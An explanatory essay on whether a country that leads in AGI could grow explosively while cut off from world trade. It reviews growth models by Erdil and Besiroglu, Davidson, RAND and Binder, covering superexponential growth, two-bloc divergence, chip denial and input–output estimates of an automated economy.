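# Can a leading AI country grow explosively while cut off from world trade?

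## The question and the terms it uses

Explosive growth usually means economic growth of 30% a year or more, about ten times the rate in rich countries today. Some economists and AI researchers think it could follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. One country, most plausibly the United States or China, may well develop AGI before the others, and its rivals might then have reasons to stop trading with it. Whether that country (the leader) could still grow explosively depends on how much a modern economy needs from abroad and how much of that AI could replace.

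One intuition is that a leading AI country could not grow explosively while cut off from world trade. Economies that grew very fast did so by buying machines they could not build, learning techniques developed abroad, and selling to foreigners what their own people were too few or too poor to buy. A country that loses all this has to make everything itself, including things it has never made, and has to take the workers and factories from other uses. AI seems even more exposed than older industries because it runs on chips that no country makes alone.

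The other intuition is that a country with AGI would need trade less, because it could produce for itself more of the labour, skill and invention that it now gets from abroad. Its AI systems could rediscover a technique that a foreign firm refused to license. Robots could build and staff factories for goods it used to import. The customers might also be domestic, because an economy that doubles every few years needs enormous quantities of steel, power equipment and chips to expand.

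Both intuitions may be right, but at different times. An economy might eventually be able to replace every import, yet stall in the first year because it lacks one of them.

### How fast is explosive, and why AI might do it

At 2% a year, output doubles in 35 years. At 30% it doubles in 2.6 years, and after ten years it is nearly fourteen times as large. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add a condition that turns out to be useful for thinking about embargoes: output has to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. A country whose output collapsed when trade stopped, and then bounced back by 30%, would fail the test. (Their definition concerns the output of the whole world, but the same test works for one country.)

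No large economy is close to growing explosively. US output grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). China's output grew by 5.0% in 2025, according to the preliminary estimate in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

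The case for a break with these rates rests on a feedback loop. An ordinary economy can use its output to add machines, but it cannot quickly add workers, because the workforce grows about as fast as the population. Each further machine per worker therefore adds less output than the one before. With AGI, an economy can use its output to build chips, power stations and robots that do the work of people. This added labour produces more output, which can be used to add still more labour. The loop requires robots as well as software, because physical work such as pouring concrete must also be automated.

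Erdil and Besiroglu work the loop through in two models. The more cautious one allows no technological progress at all. Output is

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

where L is the number of workers, human or digital, K is capital, and A is a fixed level of technology. The economy reinvests a share *s* of its output in both capital and digital workers. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the equipment for one digital worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7). They put the cost of hardware that matches a human brain at roughly $15,000, and at that price the economy has to invest about a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done and East Asian ones have far exceeded.

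This calculation holds the price of hardware constant, but an embargo would raise it. If the price doubled, the formula implies that the economy would have to invest about a third of its output. At ten times the price, it would have to invest all of it. Falling hardware costs or more efficient AI would reduce the investment needed, so these figures show how sensitive the result is to the price of hardware and are not a forecast.

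In their other model technology improves too, because some output goes into research. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the question is whether the loop outruns that drag. It does if

λ/φ + β > 1

where β measures how much output rises when the economy adds machines and AI workers at a given level of technology, and λ/φ measures how far additional research still raises technology. With an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ, taken from US data, β needs to be above 0.68. In plainer terms, doubling all the machines and AI workers would have to raise output by about 60%, and the usual assumption is that it would raise it by 100%. When the condition holds, growth is superexponential: its rate rises as the economy gets larger.

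Neither model includes national borders. Both treat output as a single good that can become chips, robots or copper as needed, so losing a foreign supplier can't cause a shortage of any particular input.

Most economists do not think AGI would speed up growth by much, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that itself takes the feedback loop seriously. Published estimates of AI's effect on output are modest compared with explosive growth. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* collects several in a table. Daron Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.9 to 1.6% in US output over ten years, and Goldman Sachs estimates 7% for the world over the same period. The highest estimate, from Aldasoro and colleagues, is 20 to 45% over ten years, and even 45% is less than four percentage points a year.

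But these estimates all assume that AI replaces human labour only in part. For AI that could do every human task, the White House chapter cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which output grows by 45% a year. So a good deal of the disagreement is about what the technology will be able to do, and a forecast of 1.6% for one kind of AI does not contradict a forecast of 45% a year for another. (The word AGI adds to the muddle. Some definitions cover intellectual work only, and some ask for "many but not all" human tasks.)

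Even so, people disagree about whether AI would cause explosive growth. An economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly if the few tasks left to people are essential, and land and energy are hard to expand by 30% a year whether people or machines do the work. Governments might also forbid such automation. Erdil and Besiroglu, who are among those more sympathetic to the idea, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against confidence in that number. Asking whether an embargo would stop explosive growth assumes that it would happen under open trade, which nobody has established.

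### What a country can lose

"Cut off from world trade" covers several losses, and AGI would not make up for all of them equally well.

A country cut off from world trade most obviously loses imported inputs, such as ores, fuels, components, and the machines that make other machines. Losing some of these would only slow production. An essential import is one whose loss would stop production and for which no substitute is quickly available.

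A country that cannot sell abroad loses the earnings that paid for its imports, and some of its factories lose the scale that kept their costs low. China is the more exposed of the two candidates. Net exports contributed 1.6 percentage points of its 5.0% growth in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. In an explosive economy, though, the domestic build-out could replace much of the lost foreign demand, provided that factories making phones and furniture could switch to making what the build-out needs.

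Foreign capital is money from abroad that pays for investment at home. China took in 747.7 billion yuan of foreign direct investment in 2025, about 0.5% of its GDP, so losing the money would hardly matter, though losing the know-how that comes with foreign factories might.

Finally, isolation could cut a country off from foreign ideas and people. Techniques spread between countries through sale, copying, migration and theft, a process economists call technology diffusion. A ban on goods does little to stop it, since research can be shared without shipping anything. AGI could make up for this loss more directly than for the others, because a country with millions of AI researchers could do without foreign engineers long before it could do without foreign ore.

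Governments can isolate a country to very different degrees. A tariff taxes goods at the border, so they still arrive but cost more. An export control bans sales of particular goods or technologies abroad, or requires a licence for them, and may cover only a small share of total trade. An embargo bans all trade with a country, or trade in certain goods. It binds only the countries that join it, so goods can still pass through the others. A blockade enforces the ban by force, usually with warships, and so stops neutral traders as well. Autarky is the most extreme case, in which a country trades nothing with the rest of the world, whether by choice or because others imposed it.

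Trade fragmentation is the division of world trade, by policy, into blocs that trade less with each other. It is milder than autarky and broader than most embargoes. A leading country in a fragmented world keeps its allies as suppliers. For the United States in particular, there is a very large difference between losing China as a supplier and losing every foreign supplier.

### Growing fast and growing faster than others

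Two questions about an isolated leader are easily confused: whether it can keep growing at 30% a year, and whether it can outgrow everyone else, so that its share of world output keeps rising until the rest is negligible. A leader could do either without the other. It might grow at 30% while its rivals copied its robots and grew just as fast, or it might grow at only 10% under an embargo and still outgrow a world growing at 2%.

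The distinction between outgrowing the world and growing in absolute terms matters because the same policy can help with one and hurt the other. Forethought is concerned with outgrowing the world, and in its analysis the leader, or its bloc, also needs to hold more than half of world output. A leader trying to outgrow the world has a motive to cut trade itself, because refusing to sell advanced technology lowers its own output but also slows the rivals who would have copied what they bought. If the goal is absolute growth, slowing rivals does not make up for the lost sales. When other countries impose the embargo, they also choose when it starts, probably when the leader is least ready for it.

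### Losing output and losing growth

An embargo can hurt an economy through a level loss or a growth-rate loss, which look alike in the first year but very different by the tenth. A level loss is a one-time fall in output, after which growth continues at the old rate. A growth-rate loss is a lasting fall in the rate of growth, so the shortfall in output compounds.

Without an embargo, an economy with an output of 100 that grows at 30% a year would reach 1,379 after ten years. If an embargo halved its output immediately but left the growth rate unchanged, output would return to 100 after 2.6 years and reach 689 after ten. If the embargo instead left output intact but cut growth to 15%, output after one year would be 115, compared with 65 in the halved economy. The halved economy would overtake the slower one during the sixth year. The slower economy would reach only 405 after ten years and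 1,637 after twenty, when the halved economy would be at about 9,500.

At 2% growth the halved economy would need 35 years to regain its old size, so a fall in output that would ruin an ordinary country might mean only a few bad years for one growing explosively. Forethought uses this reasoning to argue that a leader might accept a sudden end to trade that cut output to a third (an illustration, not an estimate), because the loss would soon be over. At 30% growth a year, the loss would be undone in a little over four years. Forethought thinks a gradual withdrawal from trade is more plausible. Output would rise throughout, but more slowly than otherwise, which is a growth-rate loss for as long as it lasts.

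This arithmetic is reassuring only if the embargo leaves the growth rate intact, which is in doubt. If the missing import is a part for the machines that make chips and robots, the embargo disrupts the feedback loop itself, and the economy may stay at its lower level until it learns to make the part.

Superexponential growth blurs the distinction further. On the curve Forethought uses to illustrate it, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy that loses half its output also grows half as fast at first. If it was growing at about 30% a year before the loss, it needs 3.8 years to recover its old size, compared with 2.6 years at a steady 30%.

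### Why the United States and China

Most of the AI build-out is happening in these two countries, which are also very large. They account for over 75% of the world's net import demand for chips and other AI hardware, according to an IMF figure reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach 2026, Associated Press). This is some evidence of their lead, and it also shows that they get equipment from abroad.

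How large the American and Chinese economies are depends on the measure. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts China ahead at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same price wherever they are made. The United States is ahead at market exchange rates, with 26.1% of world GDP, as Statistics Times (2025) calculates from IMF data. China's GDP of 140.2 trillion yuan is about $19.6 trillion at the year's average exchange rate, or 16.6% of the $118.2 trillion that the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives for the world. Purchasing power parity is probably the better guide for an isolated country, because the volume of goods it can make at home matters and what its currency can buy abroad no longer does.

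| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world output, purchasing power parity, 2025 | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| Share of world output, market exchange rates, 2025 | 26.1% | 16.6% |
| Share of world exports of goods and services, 2025 | 9.9% | 11.7% |
| Imports of goods and services as a share of GDP | 14.0% (2024) | 16.4% (2025) |

The US import ratio is a World Bank figure, republished in Trading Economics' *Imports of Goods and Services (% of GDP)*. The Chinese ratio is the imports reported in the statistics bureau's communiqué divided by GDP. Both countries trade little for their size. Their shares of world exports are well below their shares of world output at purchasing power parity, whereas Germany has 2.9% of output and 5.9% of exports.

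The percentages in the last row of the table, 14% for the United States and 16% for China, don't measure how much output each country would lose under an embargo. Some imports are conveniences that domestic goods could easily replace, while others are needed for far more production than their price suggests. In 2025, China's imports of integrated circuits came to about 3.0 trillion yuan, or 2.2% of its GDP, and its imports of crude oil came to 1.5%. These shares don't measure how much of the economy would stop without those imports.

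## Growth models of one country against the rest of the world

The growth models described so far treat the world as a single economy. Two works divide it between a leader in AI and everyone else. In the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, the researcher Tom Davidson reasons from one equation and then works through objections to it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulates a leading and a following bloc under thousands of different assumptions. Both works are mainly about whether the leader would outgrow the others, but Davidson's equation also gives the absolute growth rate of a leader on its own.

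### Why a larger economy would pull away

When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson argues that this would stop being true after AGI, because growth would become superexponential and the larger economy would grow faster. To illustrate the idea, Davidson uses the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant that measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. On this curve the growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

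That assumption is stronger than it looks, because turning output into more labour gives fast growth but not, by itself, accelerating growth. A country with twice the robots and twice the factories would produce twice as much and grow at the same percentage rate. For the growth rate to rise with size, the larger economy must also improve its technology faster, presumably by doing more research.

History offers some support for this at the scale of the whole world. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, while labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose. But large countries have not generally grown faster than small ones, probably because techniques cross borders. The curve of accelerating growth therefore describes a single country only if other countries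 mostly don't adopt its discoveries.

Suppose that they do, that world output is 100, and that k is 0.005 (a round number, not an estimate). A leader with an output of 60 starts out growing at 30% a year, and the rest of the world, with 40, at 20%. These are instantaneous rates, and they rise during the year. The table compares this case with one in which the leader starts with 25 and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, starts with 75.

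| Years from start | Leader starting at 60 | Rest starting at 40 | Leader's share | Leader starting at 25 | Bloc starting at 75 | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 1 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 29 | 120 | 19% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 33 | 300 | 10% |
| 2.5 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 36 | 1,200 | 3% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 40 | past take-off | |

After 1/(kY₀) years the denominator reaches zero and output becomes infinite. For the leader with 60, this happens after 3.3 years. No real economy could reach infinite output, but this date, called "take-off" below, is a useful marker of when growth becomes so fast that something outside the equation, such as land or energy, has to limit it.

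The smaller economy in the first case reaches an output of 60 after 20 months and then follows exactly the leader's path, always 20 months behind. The amount an economy grows in 20 months changes along that path. Davidson makes the same point with more familiar numbers. If one country's GDP is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until they double every two years, the same 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

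Such a lead also disappears if growth stops, because the follower reaches the same ceiling 20 months later. Davidson accepts this, and suggests that a leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns, above all the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources, and Davidson leaves the question open.

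### Why a leader needs half of world output

Countries that trade can use each other's machines, materials and techniques, so the equation applies to them jointly. Three countries with an output of 25 each would start growing at 12.5% if each were alone, but at 37.5% as a trading bloc. A fourth country of the same size that stays outside the bloc quickly falls behind, as the table shows. Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with its trading partners, before it can do without everyone else.

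The same threshold affects bargaining. A leader with more than half of world output can credibly threaten to stop trading, so it might get terms of trade that preserve its ability to outgrow the others. The threat isn't credible from a leader with only a quarter, because its share would shrink towards nothing if it stopped trading.

But the one-half rule assumes that every country gets the same AI at the same time, so that k is the same everywhere. If the leader's AI is better, its k is higher. Whether it keeps pace depends on k times output, so a leader with an output of 25 would keep pace with a bloc with an output of 75 if its k were three times as high.

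Davidson uses Britain as a precedent for how the United States could go from about a quarter of world output to more than half. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

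Britain's rise shows that large shifts can happen, but little else. It took four centuries, and Britain traded heavily throughout. If the United States led in AI and followed this precedent, it would also pass the halfway mark by trading, and only then could it stop. An earlier embargo would come while it was still well short of that mark.

Davidson adds allies to the American 25% of world GDP: the European Union (about 15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%). The total is 50.5%, a thin majority that depends on using market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which is probably the better measure here, the American share alone is about ten percentage points lower, and the bloc would almost certainly fall below half.

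China might gain more from a build-out that depends on heavy industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

A bloc would also have to stay together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could keep a bloc together, and that a single country faces less risk because its government can prevent a split. But a leader that relies on allies for chips or ore could lose those supplies if the allies fear being left behind later.

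A leader can still grow explosively even if others outgrow it. In the example, the isolated leader starts with an output of 25 and grows at 12.5% a year. After 4.7 years, its output reaches 60 and its growth rate is 30%. Under open trade, the whole world, with an output of 100, would have started at 50%. Isolation therefore makes the leader's initial growth much slower, in proportion to the share of the world economy it can no longer use, but it only delays explosive growth.

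But the curve guarantees that result, because any economy on it that keeps growing eventually takes off. Like the earlier models, this one treats output as a single good. Davidson acknowledges that real growth needs many different things, including roads, solar panels, robots and the machines that print advanced chips, and that no country makes all of them.

### What a sudden break would cost

Davidson responds that even a threefold fall in output would soon be over. The fall would affect every country, so a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If GDP is by then doubling every week, dominance might require only a few weeks of slower growth.

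The equation gives a less favorable result. If the leader's output falls from 60 to 20, its growth rate falls from 30% to 10%. It needs 6.7 years to regain its old size and reaches take-off after 10 years instead of 3.3. In effect, both sides move along the same curves at a third of the speed, so after three years the leader has 63% of world output instead of 86%.

The damage depends on how fast the leader was growing when trade stopped. On Davidson's curve, a lasting threefold fall delays take-off by about 2.9 times the current doubling time. If output is doubling every week, the delay is about three weeks, much as Davidson suggests. But Davidson also estimates that soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double, which would make the delay nearly three years. For a leader that has only just reached 30% growth, it would be almost seven years.

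The leader could also limit the loss by recovering quickly. An embargo doesn't destroy factories, so if most of them stand idle for lack of an imported part, output could jump back as soon as someone at home learns to make it. If the leader's output falls to a third for one year and the lost capacity then returns, take-off comes after 4.0 years instead of 3.3, a delay of eight months. So the time it takes to replace the missing imports matters more than the depth of the initial fall. Growth curves don't show how long that takes, but estimates by sector and studies of particular imports come closer.

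Davidson's illustration is also generous in letting every country lose the same two-thirds. If other countries embargoed the leader, they would still trade with one another. Suppose that the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while theirs stayed at 40. The leader would then have a third of world output and would fall further behind every year. Starting from 60 against 40, it can lose at most a third of its output, with no loss on the other side, before the others overtake it. (The others would in fact lose something, above all access to the leader's AI, so this is the harshest case.)

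Davidson thinks the leader would more likely withdraw gradually, building domestic replacements while it still imports the originals. The leader could also use its strong bargaining position to negotiate a deal that avoids the loss altogether.

These are good replies for a leader that chooses isolation, but they help much less when other countries impose it, because a gradual withdrawal requires suppliers who keep delivering. A leader that expected an embargo could start building replacements early and accept somewhat slower growth while trade was still open. It is doubtful that it would, because its companies would be giving up cheap imports to guard against an embargo that might never happen.

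### Whether rivals could copy the leader

The objection that troubles Davidson most is that technology spreads. Followers can copy techniques that a leader has to work to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing time, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train models on the outputs of any AI they can pay to use, and they can buy chips and robots and take them apart.

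A government that wanted to prevent this would have to forbid many profitable sales, and Davidson expects intense pressure to make them. AGI would give American companies abundant intellectual work, which is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. American AI might, for example, direct German workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. So Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a large lead in AI.

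If Davidson is right, a leader under open trade would depend more and more on foreign factories as its AI spread, even while its share of the profits rose. An embargo in the third year of rapid growth could then cut it off from more of the factories its growth relies on than an embargo in the first year would, though the essay doesn't discuss this implication.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in a reply to Davidson that diffusion would be too slow to matter because copying happens at human speed. If AI in China drove progress at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers who bought a new Chinese product would still need about as long as they do today to take it apart, work out how it was made, and build their own version. By then, their version would be obsolete. Spies would also learn less, because AI systems rather than people would hold most of the secrets.

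Davidson answered that other countries would have AI too. There is no obvious reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, which has the finished product to work from. The disagreement then narrowed to how good the rivals' AI would be. Kokotajlo was assuming a leader with superhuman AI and rivals at least months behind, which is an enormous gap if the transition is fast enough. Davidson granted that reverse engineering might then be too slow, but expected the gap to close once progress in AI software slowed, possibly with years of factory building still to come. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have most of the world's useful industry by then.

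The main question is whether physical industry expands while AI improves or mostly afterwards. Kokotajlo's position implies that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, unless it faced a very strong embargo or blockade. He thought even that might fail, depending on how large a manufacturing base and how much raw material a country needs to start a robot economy. Davidson was more pessimistic about at least one item, the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, built up its capacity with many years of output from its own suppliers, and Davidson expected a leader with far better AI to need many months to replicate it.

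An embargo would also slow the spread of the leader's technology to other countries, whoever imposed it. Countries cut off from the leader would have fewer of its products to take apart, less access to its AI, and no new factories built to its designs. They could still learn from published research and hacking. Isolation could therefore preserve the leader's relative position even while reducing its growth.

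How long a leader could stall without losing its lead depends on whether the follower can copy it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint in AI development, distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. Without copying, both are 20 months in the example of 60 against 40. With copying, the follower can make the same progress faster, so the catch-up time is shorter. A leader that spent longer than its catch-up time learning to make a missing part would lose its lead, although it might still grow explosively afterwards.

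### RAND's model of two blocs

The form of Davidson's curve guarantees that the larger economy pulls away. Sytsma instead models both diffusion, which narrows the gap between two blocs, and self-reinforcement, which widens it, and looks for the conditions under which each is stronger. When the gap widens by itself, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance, the leader has what the report calls a decisive economic advantage.

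Each bloc in the model makes a single good with capital, human workers, and AI that can replace a person in any task. The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower: technology quality (x), meaning how productive each bloc's AI and methods are; deployment (z), meaning how widely its economy uses AI; and hardware (h), meaning its chips, data centres and power supply. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the blocs are equal. They change over time as follows:

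Change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)

Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if z exceeds h)

Change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start, which fades after a set time. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. When λx is −0.14, for example, copying halves the technology gap in about five years. When λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the gap grows faster as it widens. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion, or self-improving AI.

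The other terms link the gaps to one another. A bloc that uses more AI learns from using it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). Because hardware limits use, the τ term reduces the leader's advantage in deployment when that exceeds its advantage in hardware. The richer bloc can spend more on hardware, and μ sets the rate. The gap in income per person, y, grows with the gaps in technology, deployment and ordinary capital.

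The lead can become self-reinforcing even if AI does not improve itself. While hardware is plentiful, this happens when βρ exceeds λx·λz, meaning that learning and wider use strengthen each other faster than copying erodes the lead. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, it happens when βμ exceeds λx·(λh + μ). In this second loop, the leading country spends income on hardware, which allows more use, which improves the AI. An embargo on chips would be meant to disrupt this loop.

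Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with each run covering 20 years. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity, which makes eight combinations. For each run, Sytsma drew the other parameters at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. The range for μ, for instance, runs from current spending on computing infrastructure, a few tenths of a percent of GDP, to a wartime-style mobilisation of 10% of GDP.

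In 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the combination, the blocs converged. In 39 to 62%, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich per person as the follower within 20 years, which requires its income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was only about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the blocs converged.

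Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-improving AI. In those runs, the leader took about ten years on average to reach that gap. The hardware loop drove 80 of the other 82 runs, and the loop between learning and use drove two.

These percentages depend on the range chosen for λx, so they are not probabilities. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five in eight draws give the leader self-improving AI by assumption. A narrower range would have produced fewer hundredfold gaps. The upper limit assumes that automating AI research speeds up software progress fourfold, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied what they can. Comparing runs with and without self-improving AI is more informative than the totals. Roughly three-quarters of the runs with it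 reached a hundredfold gap, against about one in twenty of the others.

The model also tracks only the gap between the blocs. A hundredfold gap could mean that the leader grew at 30% while the follower grew at 4%, or that the leader grew at 20% while the follower's economy shrank. So the simulations can test whether a lead becomes decisive, but they do not give the leader's growth rate.

### The nearest thing to an embargo

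Sytsma then tests whether the follower could stop the leader. Sytsma takes the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and restarts them from the moment when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, with a policy in place for the rest of the 20 years.

"Full-stack denial", the policy most like an embargo, represents strict controls on advanced chips and limits on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. The medium version reduces learning from use (β) and reinvestment in hardware (μ) by 20% each, tightens the hardware bottleneck (τ) by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. These changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version. A milder policy, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

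| Share of runs in which the policy averts a hundredfold gap | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, with self-improving AI | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial, without it | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, with self-improving AI | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, without it | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

When denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed it by an average of only 0.4 to 1.3 years in runs with self-improving AI, compared with 2.6 to 6.9 years in runs without it. Acting sooner helped. In runs with self-improving AI, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when the follower applied it well before the leader was five times as rich.

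The policy's small size explains much of this result, so it is less encouraging for an isolated leader whose AI improves itself than it first appears. If λx is 0.30, medium denial lowers it only to 0.26, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. The high success rates without self-improving AI come from only about 80 runs, many of which presumably diverged slowly enough for a modest policy to make a difference.

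The larger problem is that the model has no explicit trade in goods. The two blocs are separate economies from the start, so the leader has no foreign supplier to lose and the follower gives up nothing by applying the policy. Hardware is a single quantity that more spending can always increase. In the model, even strong denial reduces the leader's reinvestment in hardware by only 30%, whereas an embargo on a country that imports its chipmaking machines could stop its hardware from growing until it learned to build the machines itself.

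## Input–output estimates of a self-sufficient automated economy

A model with a single good cannot represent a shortage of one particular machine or metal. Input–output tables represent production more realistically because they record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to work out how fast industry could switch to making arms.

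Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, applies input–output analysis to a fully automated economy. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, sets out the calculations in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He estimates that the economy would double roughly every year, with no exports and no new technology beyond automation itself. A country under embargo could grow explosively at that rate, but whether the estimate holds for such a country depends on how the calculation treats goods that are now imported.

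### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines. Each year, its machine makers use up $40 billion of steel to produce $100 billion of machines. Both industries need machines as equipment, and a tenth of that equipment wears out every year.

| | Steel mills | Machine makers |
|---|---|---|
| Output in a year | 40 | 100 |
| Steel used up in a year | 0 | 40 |
| Machines in place | 80 | 120 |
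| Machines that wear out in a year | 8 | 12 |

Of the 100 new machines, 20 replace worn-out ones. If nobody consumes anything, the other 80 can expand the two industries. There are 200 machines in place, so both industries can grow at a rate of 0.40 a year and stay in balance. Putting all the new machines into machine making would not help for long, because the machine makers would run out of steel.

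This rate of 0.40 is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which it can reproduce all its own capital if it reinvests all output. Because new machines start work during the year, growth compounds, and a rate of 0.40 raises output by 49% a year. The threshold for explosive growth, 30% a year, corresponds to a rate of 0.26.

With hundreds of industries, the bookkeeping is the same:

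x = Ax + Dx + B·(dx/dt) + c + e

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the goods that industries use up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B·(dx/dt) is the new equipment that growing industries install. Consumption is c and exports are e. Binder sets both to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate g, which turns the equation into

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Only one solution has every industry producing something, and its growth rate, g, is the von Neumann rate. This rate describes a closed economy because the equation has no term for imports, so domestic industries must produce everything that each industry uses or installs.

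### How fast the automated economy grows

Binder uses US input–output tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and data on each industry's equipment and buildings and how quickly they wear out. The estimates assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, except that machines do all the work people did. The first estimate treats the machines' labour as free, and later ones add costs that slow growth.

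| Von Neumann growth rate, per year | Plants used as much as today | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Adding the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Adding costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Adding construction delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Growth when people consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

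The second row assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four people because it works day and night. Construction delays slow growth because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. The table allows six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots would need less downtime than human crews but machines would still need time to cool.

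The 0.59 in the middle column means that output grows by 80% a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and uses most of the rest to replace what has worn out. Machinery makes up 17% of the automated economy's output, compared with 1.1% today, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with under 5%.

The last row depends on how much people save, which the tables cannot show. Growth is roughly proportional to the share of net output that an economy reinvests, so a rate of 0.32 implies that people reinvest a little over half. If they kept consuming four-fifths, growth would be only about 0.12, or 13% a year. Binder thinks they would save far more than now, because a country that reinvested everything would soon outproduce one that did not. That pressure would presumably be strong for a leading country under embargo. Even so, an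 economy that consumed nearly half its output and ran its plants no harder than today would grow at 0.23, or 26% a year, slightly too slowly to count as explosive.

Binder repeated the free-labour estimate for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. The rates range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data look unreliable. The US rate on these tables is 0.54. The 18 countries do not include China, for which Binder found no reliable data, but Binder expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese production uses more labour.

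In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate that once AI had automated all cognitive work, robots and the infrastructure that builds them could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Much later, they think, tiny machines that assemble things at the molecular scale might copy themselves in days or weeks. This estimate is much more speculative because it rests on biological analogies and on how costs have fallen in other industries.

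Other estimates start from how soon a robot pays for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 to buy and about $25,000 a year to run. It would earn back its price in less than six months, so doubling times of a few months are conceivable. At Binder's price of $30,000, the payback time is six weeks. The economy would take longer than that to double, because another robot adds output only if it has a factory to work in, metal to shape and electricity to run on, and all of these take longer to reproduce than the robot does. In Binder's fast-growing economy, making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output.

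Robots and chips still matter more than that share suggests. A tenfold rise in their cost cuts the round-the-clock rate in the series from 0.79 to 0.46, although Binder writes that even a rise of this size would not affect growth significantly. A leader that lost its foreign chips and robot parts in an embargo might have to pay many times as much for both. Growth at 0.46 would still be explosive if the country reinvested everything, but not if it reinvested only half.

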